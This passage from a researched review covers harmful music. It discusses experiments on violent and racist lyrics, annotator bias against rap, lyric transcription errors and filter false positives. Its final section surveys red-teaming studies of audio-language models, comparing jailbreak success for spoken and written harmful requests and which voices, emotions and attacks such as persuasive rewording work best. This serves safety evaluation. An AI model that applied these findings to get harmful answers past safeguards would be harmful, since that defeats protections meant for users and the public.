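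Warburton and colleagues think violent songs lead to aggression mainly when something provokes the listener and there is an obvious way to respond. That would explain why the driving experiment found an effect when the second experiment hadn't. In unpublished work from 2013 by Hancock and others, violent music affected driving only after a provocation, which supports this explanation. But the song was also still playing during the driving experiment, while people in the earlier experiments acted after it had ended. We can't tell from these results whether the pedestrians or the timing made the difference.

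The third experiment, with 113 participants, added a video to the violent and kind songs. Participants' behaviour, this time measured by how loud and long a blast of noise they gave an opponent, again didn't change significantly. But kind lyrics with footage of fighting and bullying made people about as hostile as violent lyrics did. Hostility fell only when kind lyrics were paired with kind pictures, and then only slightly. This is direct evidence that pictures can change the effect of harmless words, and a check of the lyrics would not detect that change.

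The samples were small for designs with so many groups. Warburton and colleagues estimated that the second experiment had a 61% chance of detecting a medium effect of lyrics if one existed. The null results on behaviour are therefore weak evidence that songs have no effect. The positive results are also less certain, because effects that reach significance in small studies tend to be overestimated.

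Other researchers give musical tone more weight. *Eminem v. Rambo*, by Warburton, Gilmour and Laczkowski, describes an earlier review by Roberts, Christenson and Gentile, which suggested that an angry tone affects aggressive behaviour much more than violent lyrics do. Krahé and Bieneck found in 2012 that unpleasant music without lyrics worsened people's mood and made them more aggressive, while pleasant music did the reverse. Yu and others found in 2019 that people behaved more helpfully after hearing lyrics with music than after only reading them. Tone therefore probably has some effect of its own, although strong lyrics mattered more in Warburton and colleagues' experiments.

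All these experiments measure whether a song makes its listener more aggressive, not how it affects the person it mocks. A condolence song set to a circus march might humiliate the bereaved without making most listeners more aggressive. The finding that lyrics outweigh tone applies to aggression and may not hold for ridicule, where the music can reverse the meaning of the words.

### White-power rock in a waiting room

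Racist songs can affect decisions seemingly unrelated to music. In *Does the Music Matter?*, LaMarre, Knobloch-Westerwick and Hoplamazian (2012) had white college students wait in a room where one of three kinds of music played softly. According to Ohio State University's *Rock, Pop, White Power* (2012), the 148 students waited for seven minutes and then advised on how to divide money between four student groups, whose descriptions differed only in the groups' names. One group was for rural and agricultural studies, which students in earlier tests had associated with white people.

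The approximate shares of the money, in per cent, were:

| Music | Rural and agricultural | Latino American | African American | Arab American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart pop | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Mainstream rock | 35 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| White-power rock | 40 | 25 | 16 | 15 |

The white-power songs sounded much like the mainstream rock apart from their lyrics, so a developer who expected hateful music to sound hateful would have missed them. One of the bands, Prussian Blue, was two teenage girls who played fairly mellow music. The words therefore probably explain most of the difference between the two groups of rock listeners. LaMarre told the Minnesota Daily that the student groups that lost money were the ones the songs targeted.

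The difference between rock and pop is harder to explain. Neither set had lyrics about race, and LaMarre and colleagues think the rock reminded white students of their own group. But Bruce Springsteen's music on the rock playlist may have made them think of small towns and farms, which would also lead them to favour a centre for rural studies. The playlists differed in artists and lyrics too, and no group waited in silence.

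If the researchers are right, a style of music can influence people through its associations, even without hateful words. That would fit with how the tune of "L'amour toujours" now reminds some listeners of a racist chant. But developers can't sensibly use this effect to decide which music to block, because a rule based on it would also block Bruce Springsteen's.

### Listeners who chose the music

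Laboratory participants rarely choose what they hear, and fans can react very differently from other listeners. Thompson and colleagues found in 2019 that fans of violent death metal reported joy and empowerment after listening, while other people reported tension, fear and anger. Warburton and colleagues' participants were mostly students, and 75 of the 88 in the first experiment were women. Their average response doesn't predict how a metal fan will respond to a metal song they asked for.

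It may be a better guide for people who hear a song against their will, such as a neighbour behind a thin wall. Feeling joyful also doesn't prove that a fan's behaviour is unaffected. In Warburton and colleagues' second experiment, people who had listened to more violent music in the past tended to be somewhat more aggressive in general (r = 0.25). The music could have contributed to this, or aggressive people could like such music more.

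Studies outside the laboratory have found similar links. In a 1992 study, aggressive acts at a locked treatment facility fell by 48% after it removed the music channel MTV, compared with the previous 33 weeks. However, MTV showed videos as well as playing songs, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the facility. Coyne and Padilla-Walker followed teenagers for a year and found that those who listened to aggressive music became more aggressive, even after allowing for how aggressive they were at the start. This makes it less likely that aggressive teenagers were just choosing aggressive songs, but some other influence could still explain both their music choices and their aggression.

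Not every experiment finds an effect. *Sexually Degrading Music Videos and Lyrics* (Sprankle, End and Bretz, 2012) assigned 187 male students to one of four conditions, with or without sexually degrading lyrics and with or without sexually degrading images. Neither the lyrics nor the images significantly changed the men's aggression towards women or their agreement with myths about rape. The study was larger than any of the four by Warburton and colleagues. Their second experiment also came close to being a failed replication of the 2011 study, since it used the same hot sauce test and found no effect of lyrics.

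A recent review by Marín-Liébana and Ibias is much more positive. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals the powerful psychological impact of song lyrics*, reports that they reviewed 82 studies and combined the results of 34 experiments. Lyrics had medium effects on attitudes and on thinking and behaviour, and a large effect on emotions. Marín-Liébana was struck that the effects on all 42 variables they analysed were in the direction of the lyrics' message.

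That much agreement is also a reason for caution. If 42 separate experiments each compared two groups of 20 people, and the true effect were half a standard deviation, about one in 17 would point the wrong way by chance, and all 42 would agree only about 9% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the real results weren't all independent or based on groups of that size. But the review included only studies from peer-reviewed journals, and experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one.

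### A song about suicide

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The song's narrator calls the number and tells a counsellor that they no longer want to live. In the video, which came out four months later, a young man bullied for being gay makes the call, and his life begins to improve.

Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls*, analysed daily counts of Lifeline calls and suicides in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They used the years before the song's release to estimate what would have happened without it. They used tweet counts to identify when the song was getting the most attention, and chose the three days after its release, the 28 days after Logic performed at the MTV Video Music Awards and the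 three days after he performed at the Grammys.

In simplified form, their model was:

daily count = expected count + *β* × *D* + effects of other events + random variation

*D* is 1 on each of the 34 chosen days and 0 on all others, so *β* is the average change on a day of strong attention. For calls, *β* was about 292, or 9,915 extra calls over the 34 days, 6.9% more than expected. For suicides, it was −7.2, or 245 fewer deaths over the same days, 5.5% fewer than expected. The model also included other events that might have affected these counts, such as celebrity suicides and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*.

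The increase in calls is well supported. It was significant after each of the three events, and the 95% confidence interval for the total is 6,594 to 13,236 additional calls. The evidence for a fall in suicides is weaker. The 95% interval is 36 to 453 fewer deaths, and the fall was significant only when the researchers combined the three events. It was no longer significant when they added two smaller peaks in attention, around the video's release and a news report about the song. Deaths around both of these peaks were slightly above the expected number, though within the range of chance.

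A rise in calls to the Lifeline wouldn't by itself prove that the song helped. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* uses the number of calls to estimate how many people are thinking about suicide. Earlier peaks in calls usually followed harmful events, such as a celebrity's death, and suicides often rose too. After Logic's song, calls rose while deaths appeared to fall, which makes it more likely that people were seeking help and less likely that the song had caused new distress.

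The study still can't show that the song prevented any deaths. Nobody knows whether the callers had heard it, and the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* describes the research as well designed but unable to establish causality. Three of the twelve authors had worked for the organisation that runs the Lifeline. In an editorial quoted by Medical Xpress (2021), Alexandra Pitman of University College London called for more research into how such a song might work. The phone number, the story of recovery and a famous singer's appearance on national television could each have contributed.

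Laboratory experiments that assign songs at random can show that a song caused a difference in behavior, but only in minor behavior, such as how large a portion of sauce someone serves, and usually only within minutes. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues counted deaths across a whole country, but they had no comparable population that was not exposed to the song. Neither method can predict what one person will do after hearing one song.

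Even with these doubts, the Logic study is good evidence against judging a song by its topic. *13 Reasons Why* also dealt with suicide, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found a rise in suicides among Americans aged 10 to 19 after its release. Critics objected to how the series portrayed suicide, while the narrator of Logic's song finds help. A filter that blocked every work whose narrator wants to die would block both. Reading the complete lyrics would at least let a filter check how the story ends, although a hopeful ending would not make every such song safe.

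### Human singers and generated songs

None of these experiments used AI-generated music. Warburton and colleagues used songs from a professional studio, all sung by the same man. The words of a generated song may affect people in much the same way, but listeners might react differently if they know that nobody sang it. A generated song can also name its listener, which the laboratory songs didn't do.

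Song generators would make such differences easier to test, since researchers could produce hundreds of songs instead of writing a handful. But they would have to control the songs carefully, because a generator such as SongGen gives a different result on every run, so new lyrics might come with a different tune or a rougher voice. With a system that produces vocals and accompaniment separately, such as SongCreator, researchers could at least keep the same accompaniment and change the vocals.

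## Labelling and detecting harm in recordings

Before a developer can tune a song generator for safety or test a filter, someone has to label a set of songs as harmful or harmless. People usually label the first few thousand, and a detector trained on their decisions labels the rest. If those people judge some kinds of music more harshly than others, the detector will probably learn the same bias.

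### The same lyrics as rap and as country

"Bad Man's Blunder" is a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio. Its narrator feels mean one evening, shoots a deputy and ends up cornered by a sheriff in Mexico. In the 1990s Carrie Fried asked people to read the lyrics, telling some that they came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. People who thought they were reading rap reacted more negatively.

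Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, repeated the test online with 126 people. Participants rated 14 statements about whether the lyrics were offensive, needed regulation or described real events. Reactions to "rap" were again more negative overall, though the difference in offensiveness alone wasn't significant. A second experiment, with 244 people, used a fight scene from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue". A third, with 325, returned to the Kingston Trio and added a group that saw no genre label. The average ratings in these two experiments, from 1 to 9 with higher meaning more negative, were:

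| Lyrics and rating | Called rap | Called country | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny Cash, overall | 4.69 | 4.20 | not tested |
| Johnny Cash, needs regulation | 4.66 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Kingston Trio, overall | 4.72 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Kingston Trio, offensive | 5.51 | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| Kingston Trio, needs regulation | 4.87 | 4.14 | 4.13 |

These differences are modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but they matter more once a rating becomes a yes-or-no label. If a developer counted any overall rating above 6 as "harmful" and the ratings followed a bell curve, about 12% of readers would flag the Johnny Cash lyrics when they were presented as country, and 19% when they were presented as rap.

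The unlabelled group gave almost the same ratings as the country group, so the difference came from "rap" making readers harsher rather than "country" making them more lenient. In the third experiment, Dunbar and colleagues also told readers whether the songwriter was Black or white, and this made no significant difference. Race could still be part of the explanation. Readers may associate rap with Black musicians whoever wrote a particular song, and some may have guessed the study's purpose when it mentioned race.

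Hiding the genre from annotators may not be enough to remove the bias. In *Character judgements of rap music fans*, Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026) described an 18-year-old to 504 people and showed them the crude, violent lyrics of his favourite song. They labelled the song rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or gave no genre. The label had no significant effect on how sexually aggressive or capable of murder people thought he was. But when asked for the genre, more than 80% said rap, including 90% of those who had read that it was pop. People with a lower opinion of rap also judged him more harshly. The Johnny Cash lyrics that Dunbar and colleagues used could have come from several genres, so a label could change how people read them, whereas most readers in the newer study recognised the lyrics as rap whatever the label.

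The labelling task can also influence the labels. Dunbar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found a song more graphic if they believed it was banned, and more supportive of suicide if they had read that it might harm listeners. Annotators who know they are looking for harmful songs get a similar cue. A developer could mix in many harmless songs, or measure the bias by showing annotators some of the same lyrics under different genre names.

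### How often annotators agree

Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, measured how far four native speakers of Punjabi agreed about songs in their language. The researchers cut 397 songs into 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds. The annotators worked from the lyrics and the music video, and considered the sound when they needed to. All four labelled the same 158 segments, which allowed the researchers to calculate Fleiss' kappa:

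κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators each call 30% of segments toxic, which is close to the share in this dataset, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.65 would then mean they agree about 85% of the time.

| What the annotators judged | Kappa |
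|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
| Misogyny | 0.67 |
| Toxic or not | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.64 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |
| Sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) | 0.25 |

Annotators agreed most on swear words, which they could point to. They agreed less on gang references, which often require local knowledge, as the dispute over the London drill track showed. Agreement on casteism was no better than chance, but the shared segments contained too few examples for a reliable figure. Of the judgements in the table, annotators agreed least on a segment's emotional character, so emotion labels may be especially hard to collect.

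Songs don't seem unusually hard to label. For written social media posts, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 when annotators chose between hateful, offensive and neutral. That task had three options instead of two, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Only one person labelled each of the other 2,238 Punjabi segments, or 93% of the total, so possible disagreement over those labels is easy to overlook in the finished dataset. A detector trained on them would be trained to reproduce one annotator's opinion of a gang reference as if it were fact.

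### Turning singing into text

A company that runs its own generator often has the lyrics in writing. A platform that receives a finished song usually doesn't, so it needs lyric transcription before a text filter can check the words. Researchers measure transcription with the word error rate, which Syed, Meresman Higgs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper*, define as:

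word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually sung

If a singer sings ten words and the program gets one wrong and leaves one out, the rate is 20%. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) compares several systems on English speech and on whole English songs with backing music. Their word error rates were:

| System | Clear audiobooks | Accented conversation | Whole songs |
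|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.6% | 16.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9% | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | 1.4% | 28.6% | 30.7% |
| Doubao-ASR | 2.8% | 20.4% | 33.5% |

All four systems made at least four times as many errors on songs as on audiobooks, but audiobooks are among the easiest speech to transcribe, and two of the systems did better on songs than on conversations in accented English. The developers of Qwen3-ASR chose the songs and conversations themselves, which may favour their system. The other companies have since released newer models.

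Accompaniment explains some, but not all, of the transcription errors on songs. Syed and colleagues tested Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI, on 39 English songs. With their best method for splitting up a song, the word error rate was 22.7% on the full mix, 20.1% after software had isolated the voice, and 15.0% on the original studio vocals without instruments.

Missing words were more common than wrong ones in the studio vocals. Backing vocals were affected most. They made up about 5% of the words in these songs, and Whisper left out roughly two thirds of those words when transcribing the full mix. Some were probably "ooh" or "la", but a filter relying on the transcript would also miss an insult in the backing vocals. Syed and colleagues excluded one song from the test because nobody could understand its screamed lyrics, so these figures don't cover the hardest cases.

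Some transcription errors change the meaning of a line. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) sorts 200 errors from its best model. In about a quarter, the model replaced a word with a similar-sounding one of different meaning, such as "old men" for "hand". Another 12% involved short function words that the model dropped or added, including two Greek words for "not", and dropping one of these can make a plea against violence read as a call for it.

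Training transcription models on songs reduces their errors. *VietLyrics* (2025) reports error rates of 38% and 49% for two existing systems on Vietnamese songs, and about 24% for a version of Whisper trained on such songs. Even 24% is too high for a filter that depends on the meaning of whole sentences.

Suppose a veiled threat depends on three words in one line of a song: a neighbour's name, a verb and a place. If each word has a 0.2 probability of being misheard, independently of the others, the chance that the transcript contains all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance that it contains at least one is about 99%, so transcription errors make it much harder to detect threats than to find repeated swear words. In real songs errors aren't independent, since a noisy chorus can spoil a whole line. If one line in five were lost completely and the rest were clear, the transcript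 would contain all three words 80% of the time.

### Explicit lyrics, rap and dialect

The simplest detector of explicit lyrics is a list of words. *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me* (2019) describes a list built automatically from 179,000 lyrics, about 17,000 of which the streaming service Deezer had marked as explicit. The program picked out words that were typical of the explicit songs, including swear words but also "holla", "homie" and "rapper". Some genres were heavily overrepresented among the explicit songs, so the program had partly learned to recognise genre, and it would rate a friendly song as slightly more explicit for containing the word "homie".

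Newer detectors use language models, which can consider a whole verse. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) reports that one trained on Spanish-language reggaeton and trap was more accurate than older text classifiers. Choosing harmful and harmless examples from the same genres is a good idea because it prevents a detector from succeeding by recognising the genre. But experts had labelled only 100 songs. Even if all 100 had been used for testing and the model had got 90 right, its true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 83% to 94%. The paper suggests connecting the model to Spotify or Apple Music, which seems premature.

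Streaming services' existing labels are a poor substitute. *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (2026) found some sexually explicit content in 623 songs, of which only 167, or 27%, carried Spotify's explicit flag. Spotify gets these flags from rights-holders and publishes no criteria for them. The paper's language model counted songs with any explicit content, so many of the unflagged ones may be mild. Still, a detector trained on Spotify's flags would learn to predict which songs rights-holders choose to flag.

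Dialect adds transcription errors before the lyrics reach the filter. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, studied transcripts of speech from 13 men with non-standard British accents. About 10% of the transcript was wrong, and most of the substituted words changed the meaning. The substitutions often affected verbs and proper nouns, which a filter needs to identify who is threatening whom. Singing in the same accents would probably be harder to transcribe.

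For African American English, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a 52.8% error rate for wav2vec 2.0, an older model, which made more errors in utterances with more features of the dialect. Some differences between machine and human transcripts are not machine errors. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of African American English and found that they differed from each other in 10% to 20% of words.

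A detector may flag a rapper's harmless lyrics because they use typical rap vocabulary, yet miss a real threat in another of the rapper's songs because the lyrics were transcribed badly.

### Hostile speech

Some detectors use the sound as well as the words, but nearly all are for speech. In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected short clips in 30 languages. Annotators marked whether each clip was toxic and whether the cause was particular words, a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a threat. The researchers then trained a detector that could work from either the sound or a transcript.

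AUC here is the probability that the detector scores a random toxic clip higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results showed no advantage in working directly from sound. In English, the detector reached 0.63 from sound and 0.75 from a transcript. Across all 30 languages, the averages were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

This may be because the researchers used text classifiers to find clips that were likely to be toxic. They acknowledge that this may bias the dataset towards toxicity that is visible in text. Annotators would rarely have heard a sneering "Well done, Anna", because the words alone are not toxic.

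Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, paid more attention to tone. They labelled 52,062 clips of Mandarin speech and recorded whether the toxicity came from specific words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone. They trained detectors on different kinds of information and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clips that are really toxic with the share of toxic clips that the detector finds:

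| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Emotion features only | 48.0% |
| Transcript only | 57.5% |
| General sound features only | 60.9% |
| Transcript and emotion | 62.5% |
| All three | 64.2% |

Adding emotion to the transcript raised the score by five points, so tone helps when a detector also has the words. The general sound features probably contain information about words too, so their score doesn't measure tone alone. The best combination missed more than a third of the toxic clips, and about 35% of its flags were wrong.

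Luo and colleagues also used a text classifier to choose most of their clips, cutting 770,000 to 52,000. The dataset therefore contains few examples of polite words said cruelly, and the experiment can't measure how well a detector would recognise them. *Beyond Content* (2026) continues this work with another speech dataset and a detector designed to use non-verbal cues.

These detectors may not work on songs. A growl or a shout is a fairly good sign of anger in conversation, but both are normal in metal. Singers also follow a melody, so rising pitch is weaker evidence of their feelings than it would be in speech. Developers would need sung examples, including insults sung gently and harmless screaming.

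### Tune and mood on their own

None of these detectors assesses whether a melody alone is harmful. A program could compare a song with a list of banned tunes, but someone would already have decided which tunes were harmful. To assess an unfamiliar melody, a model would have to account for both the music and what it means to a particular audience.

General-purpose models are still weak at understanding music. In *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of musical understanding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% and the next best model 46%. On average, the models did better with notation, given as text or images, than with audio, and GPT-5 scored below chance on audio. Gemini's lead suggests that models are improving, but a model that can't follow a melody is unlikely to detect when the melody is meant to mock the lyrics.

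The closest thing to a detector of harmful emotional tone is the emotion-only version that Luo and colleagues tested. Of the clips it flagged, 57% were toxic, compared with 32% of all clips, so an angry voice alone was some evidence of harm. But the evidence was weak, as the detector's F1 score of 48.0% was slightly lower than the 48.6% it would have got by flagging every clip.

Detecting harm by looking for negative sentiment would work even less well on the Punjabi songs. Kaur and colleagues' annotators marked 70% of the toxic segments as positive in sentiment and only 14% as negative. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about sentiment, but cheerful songs about violence are clearly common in the dataset. A filter that blocked gloomy or angry music would miss most of these songs and block many harmless sad ones.

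### A million songs

As with refusals, most of a filter's flags can be mistakes when harmful songs are rare, even if the detector is much better than these. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives a million songs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that its filter catches 95% of the harmful songs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful songs | Harmless songs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
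| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 |

The filter flags 20,930 songs, and only 4.5% of them are harmful. If each song lasts three minutes, listening to every flagged song would take over 1,000 hours. The platform would have to cut the share of harmless songs that get flagged from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct, while still catching the same number of harmful songs.

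Luo and colleagues' best detector wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless clips. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 160,000 of a million harmless songs, although a text classifier had already marked their harmless clips as suspicious, so they were harder to classify than average.

The 2% is also an average, and the rate can differ widely between genres. If one song in ten is rap, the filter could wrongly flag 6% of harmless rap songs and 1.6% of everything else and still average 2%. Rap would then account for about 30% of the wrong flags.

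A second check of the flagged songs can remove many false alarms. If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 69% of the songs flagged by both would be harmful. Two filters trained on the same explicit labels would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the sound of the recording or the judgment of a reviewer who knows the genre and dialect.

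## Tests of models that listen: does safety learned from text carry over to sound?

An audio-language model could serve as the second check on a flagged song, since it works from the recording itself. The language model inside it has usually been safety-tuned on text. To test whether that tuning still works on sound, researchers give a model the same harmful request as text and as a recording, then compare the answers.

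### The same request in six emotions

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A text-to-speech system read each request in a neutral voice and with five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This made 16 recordings of every request, or 8,320 in all, with the same words and speaker characteristics. At least three people listened to each recording, and the researchers replaced it if the listeners disagreed about its emotion or intensity.

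They then played the recordings to ten audio-language models and scored the answers in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". For the unsafe rate, GPT-4o read each answer and judged whether it followed the request and gave harmful information. The results, in per cent, with speech averaged over the six emotions, were:

| Model | Non-refusal, text | Non-refusal, speech | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, speech |
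|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 87.0 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 | 75.2 | 48.5 | 73.6 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4 | 79.6 | 45.2 | 68.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9 | 29.6 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
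| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The non-refusal rate and the unsafe rate can move in opposite directions. When requests were spoken instead of written, SpeechGPT's non-refusal rate more than tripled but its unsafe rate fell, perhaps because the model misheard requests or said nothing useful. An answer can also contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful. SALMONN 13B gave unsafe answers to 48.5% of the written requests, but only 30.4% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 18% were unsafe despite containing one.

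Nine of the ten models refused less often in speech than in text. The unsafe rate was higher for speech in six models and lower in four. Feng and colleagues conclude that safety is more fragile in speech. The average unsafe rates support this, at 14.7% for text and 19.9% for speech, but nearly all of the difference comes from SALMONN 13B and Typhoon-audio. Without those two models, the averages are 6.7% for text and 7.1% for speech.

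The tone of voice that produced the most unsafe answers varied by model. It was an angry voice for Typhoon-audio and MiniCPM, and a sad voice for both Qwen models. For SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT it was the neutral voice, so emotion made those models slightly safer on average.

Feng and colleagues also stress that medium intensity often posed the greatest risk. To test this, they compared the three intensities of the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate for each model. Medium intensity had the highest rate in five models, low in two and high in two, while Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at all three. Some of the differences were tiny. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave seven unsafe answers out of 520 at medium intensity and six at low. If intensity made no difference, medium would still come out highest in at least five of the nine models without a tie about 14% of the time.

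The largest effect of intensity came at the strong end, which contradicts the claim about medium intensity. MiniCPM gave 18 unsafe answers to mildly angry requests, 19 to moderately angry ones and 88 to very angry ones. The study doesn't establish why. The model may have responded to the anger, or the shouting may have changed how it processed the words.

### Text and speech in twelve models

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, compared text and speech in 12 models, using 246 harmful requests from four collections. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the person making the request. For plain requests, with no jailbreak, the average success rate was 17.0% in text and 21.5% in speech. Four models differed greatly from the rest:

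| Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% |
| Average of the other eight | 12.1% | 13.7% |

Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the overall result reverses, to 18.2% for text and 15.8% for speech. Peng and colleagues think those two models had too little safety tuning for audio. They attribute the lower speech rates of Spirit LM and SpeechGPT to poor performance on audio generally, so those rates don't show that speech is safer. A model that becomes better at understanding speech could give more harmful answers even if its safety tuning stayed the same.

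The researchers also plotted how the last layer of three models represented harmless, harmful and jailbreak requests. In LLaMA-Omni, the three kinds were well separated as text but formed a single cluster as speech. This fits its results, because a model can hardly refuse only the harmful requests if it represents them just like harmless ones. Qwen2-Audio uses a similar encoder but kept the three kinds apart in speech too, and its success rates were almost equal, at 6.9% for text and 7.3% for speech.

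Peng and colleagues recommend a third design, used in GLM-4-Voice, that turns speech into discrete tokens and trains the model on mixed sequences of speech and text. In their main comparison, the figures for this model are 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech. However, their comparison of different voices lists 26.4% for the same model and standard recordings, so the text and speech results may be less close than they look. Spirit LM and SpeechGPT also use discrete tokens, but their text and speech results were far apart.

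The voice mattered less than the model. Average success rates stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across male and female voices, four English accents, four text-to-speech systems and recordings by six people. Translating the requests into nine other languages lowered the average to between 6.5% and 18.9%, perhaps only because the models understood less.

Other comparisons also find that whether audio or text is less safe depends on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often in audio than in text against OpenAI's model, by about ten percentage points, but that Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to text.

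### Is safety lost, or are weaknesses inherited?

Researchers have two accounts of what happens to safety learned from text when a model is given sound. In the older one, that safety is lost because developers train a language model to refuse written requests, then attach an audio encoder whose output the safety tuning never covered. The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) takes this view, noting that models often accept spoken requests that they refuse in writing. LLaMA-Omni is a good example.

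Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, worry about the opposite case. Developers train newer models to represent a spoken sentence much as they represent the same sentence in writing. If they succeed, a jailbreak that works in text should also work when someone reads it aloud, so the model inherits the weaknesses of text. The researchers state this as a limit on how far the two can differ:

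|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ ÷ 2)

Here δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's representations of spoken and written requests. This divergence is zero when the two have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more. In the simplified model, the chance of an unsafe answer depends only on the representation, so it can't differ between speech and text by more than the two distributions do. The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that difference to √(δ ÷ 2).

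If δ is 0.02, the unsafe rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If δ is 2, the limit is 100 points, which any two rates satisfy.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 100 harmful requests, both plain and rewritten with three text jailbreaks. They scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Answers to plain requests averaged 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. With the most transferable jailbreak, which rewords requests persuasively, answers averaged 0.82 in text and 0.70 when a synthetic voice read the request out. All four attacks designed for audio averaged lower than 0.70, and the best of them reached 0.62.

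They also estimated the divergence for two models. For the persuasive jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence was 0.02, and the harmfulness score was 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech. The difference of 0.09 is just within the predicted limit of 0.10. A jailbreak that depends on written formatting had a divergence of 3.33 on the same model, and its score fell from 0.62 in text to 0.36 in speech because reading it aloud removed much of what made it work.

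These estimates are less certain than the proof. The researchers compressed each representation to 15 numbers before measuring the divergence. Compression can only hide differences, so the true divergence could be higher than estimated, and the guarantee weaker.

The theory behind the "alignment curse" also predicts that safety can carry over from text to speech. If a model rarely gives unsafe answers to written requests and represents speech in nearly the same way as text, it must also rarely give unsafe answers to spoken requests. Chen and colleagues mention this in an appendix, but warn that someone could break the link between speech and text by manipulating the sound itself.

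Comparing jailbreak success in speech and text doesn't separate the two accounts well, because both predict that many jailbreaks will work in speech. They differ more clearly on plain requests, and on what should happen if a developer improves safety using text alone:

| Account | Plain harmful requests | After more safety tuning on text only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is lost on the way to sound | More unsafe answers to speech than to text | Text improves, speech improves little |
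| Speech inherits the behaviour of text | Similar rates for both | Both improve by similar amounts |

A good experiment would compare several versions of one model that differ only in how closely they tie speech to text. Researchers would give each version more safety tuning on text and measure how often it responded unsafely to speech before and after. They would also need to check that every version understood the recordings. If responses to speech became safer only in the closely tied versions, that would be strong evidence that safety carries over from text to speech. If responses stayed unsafe even in those versions, safety would be getting lost somewhere that the measure of closeness doesn't capture.

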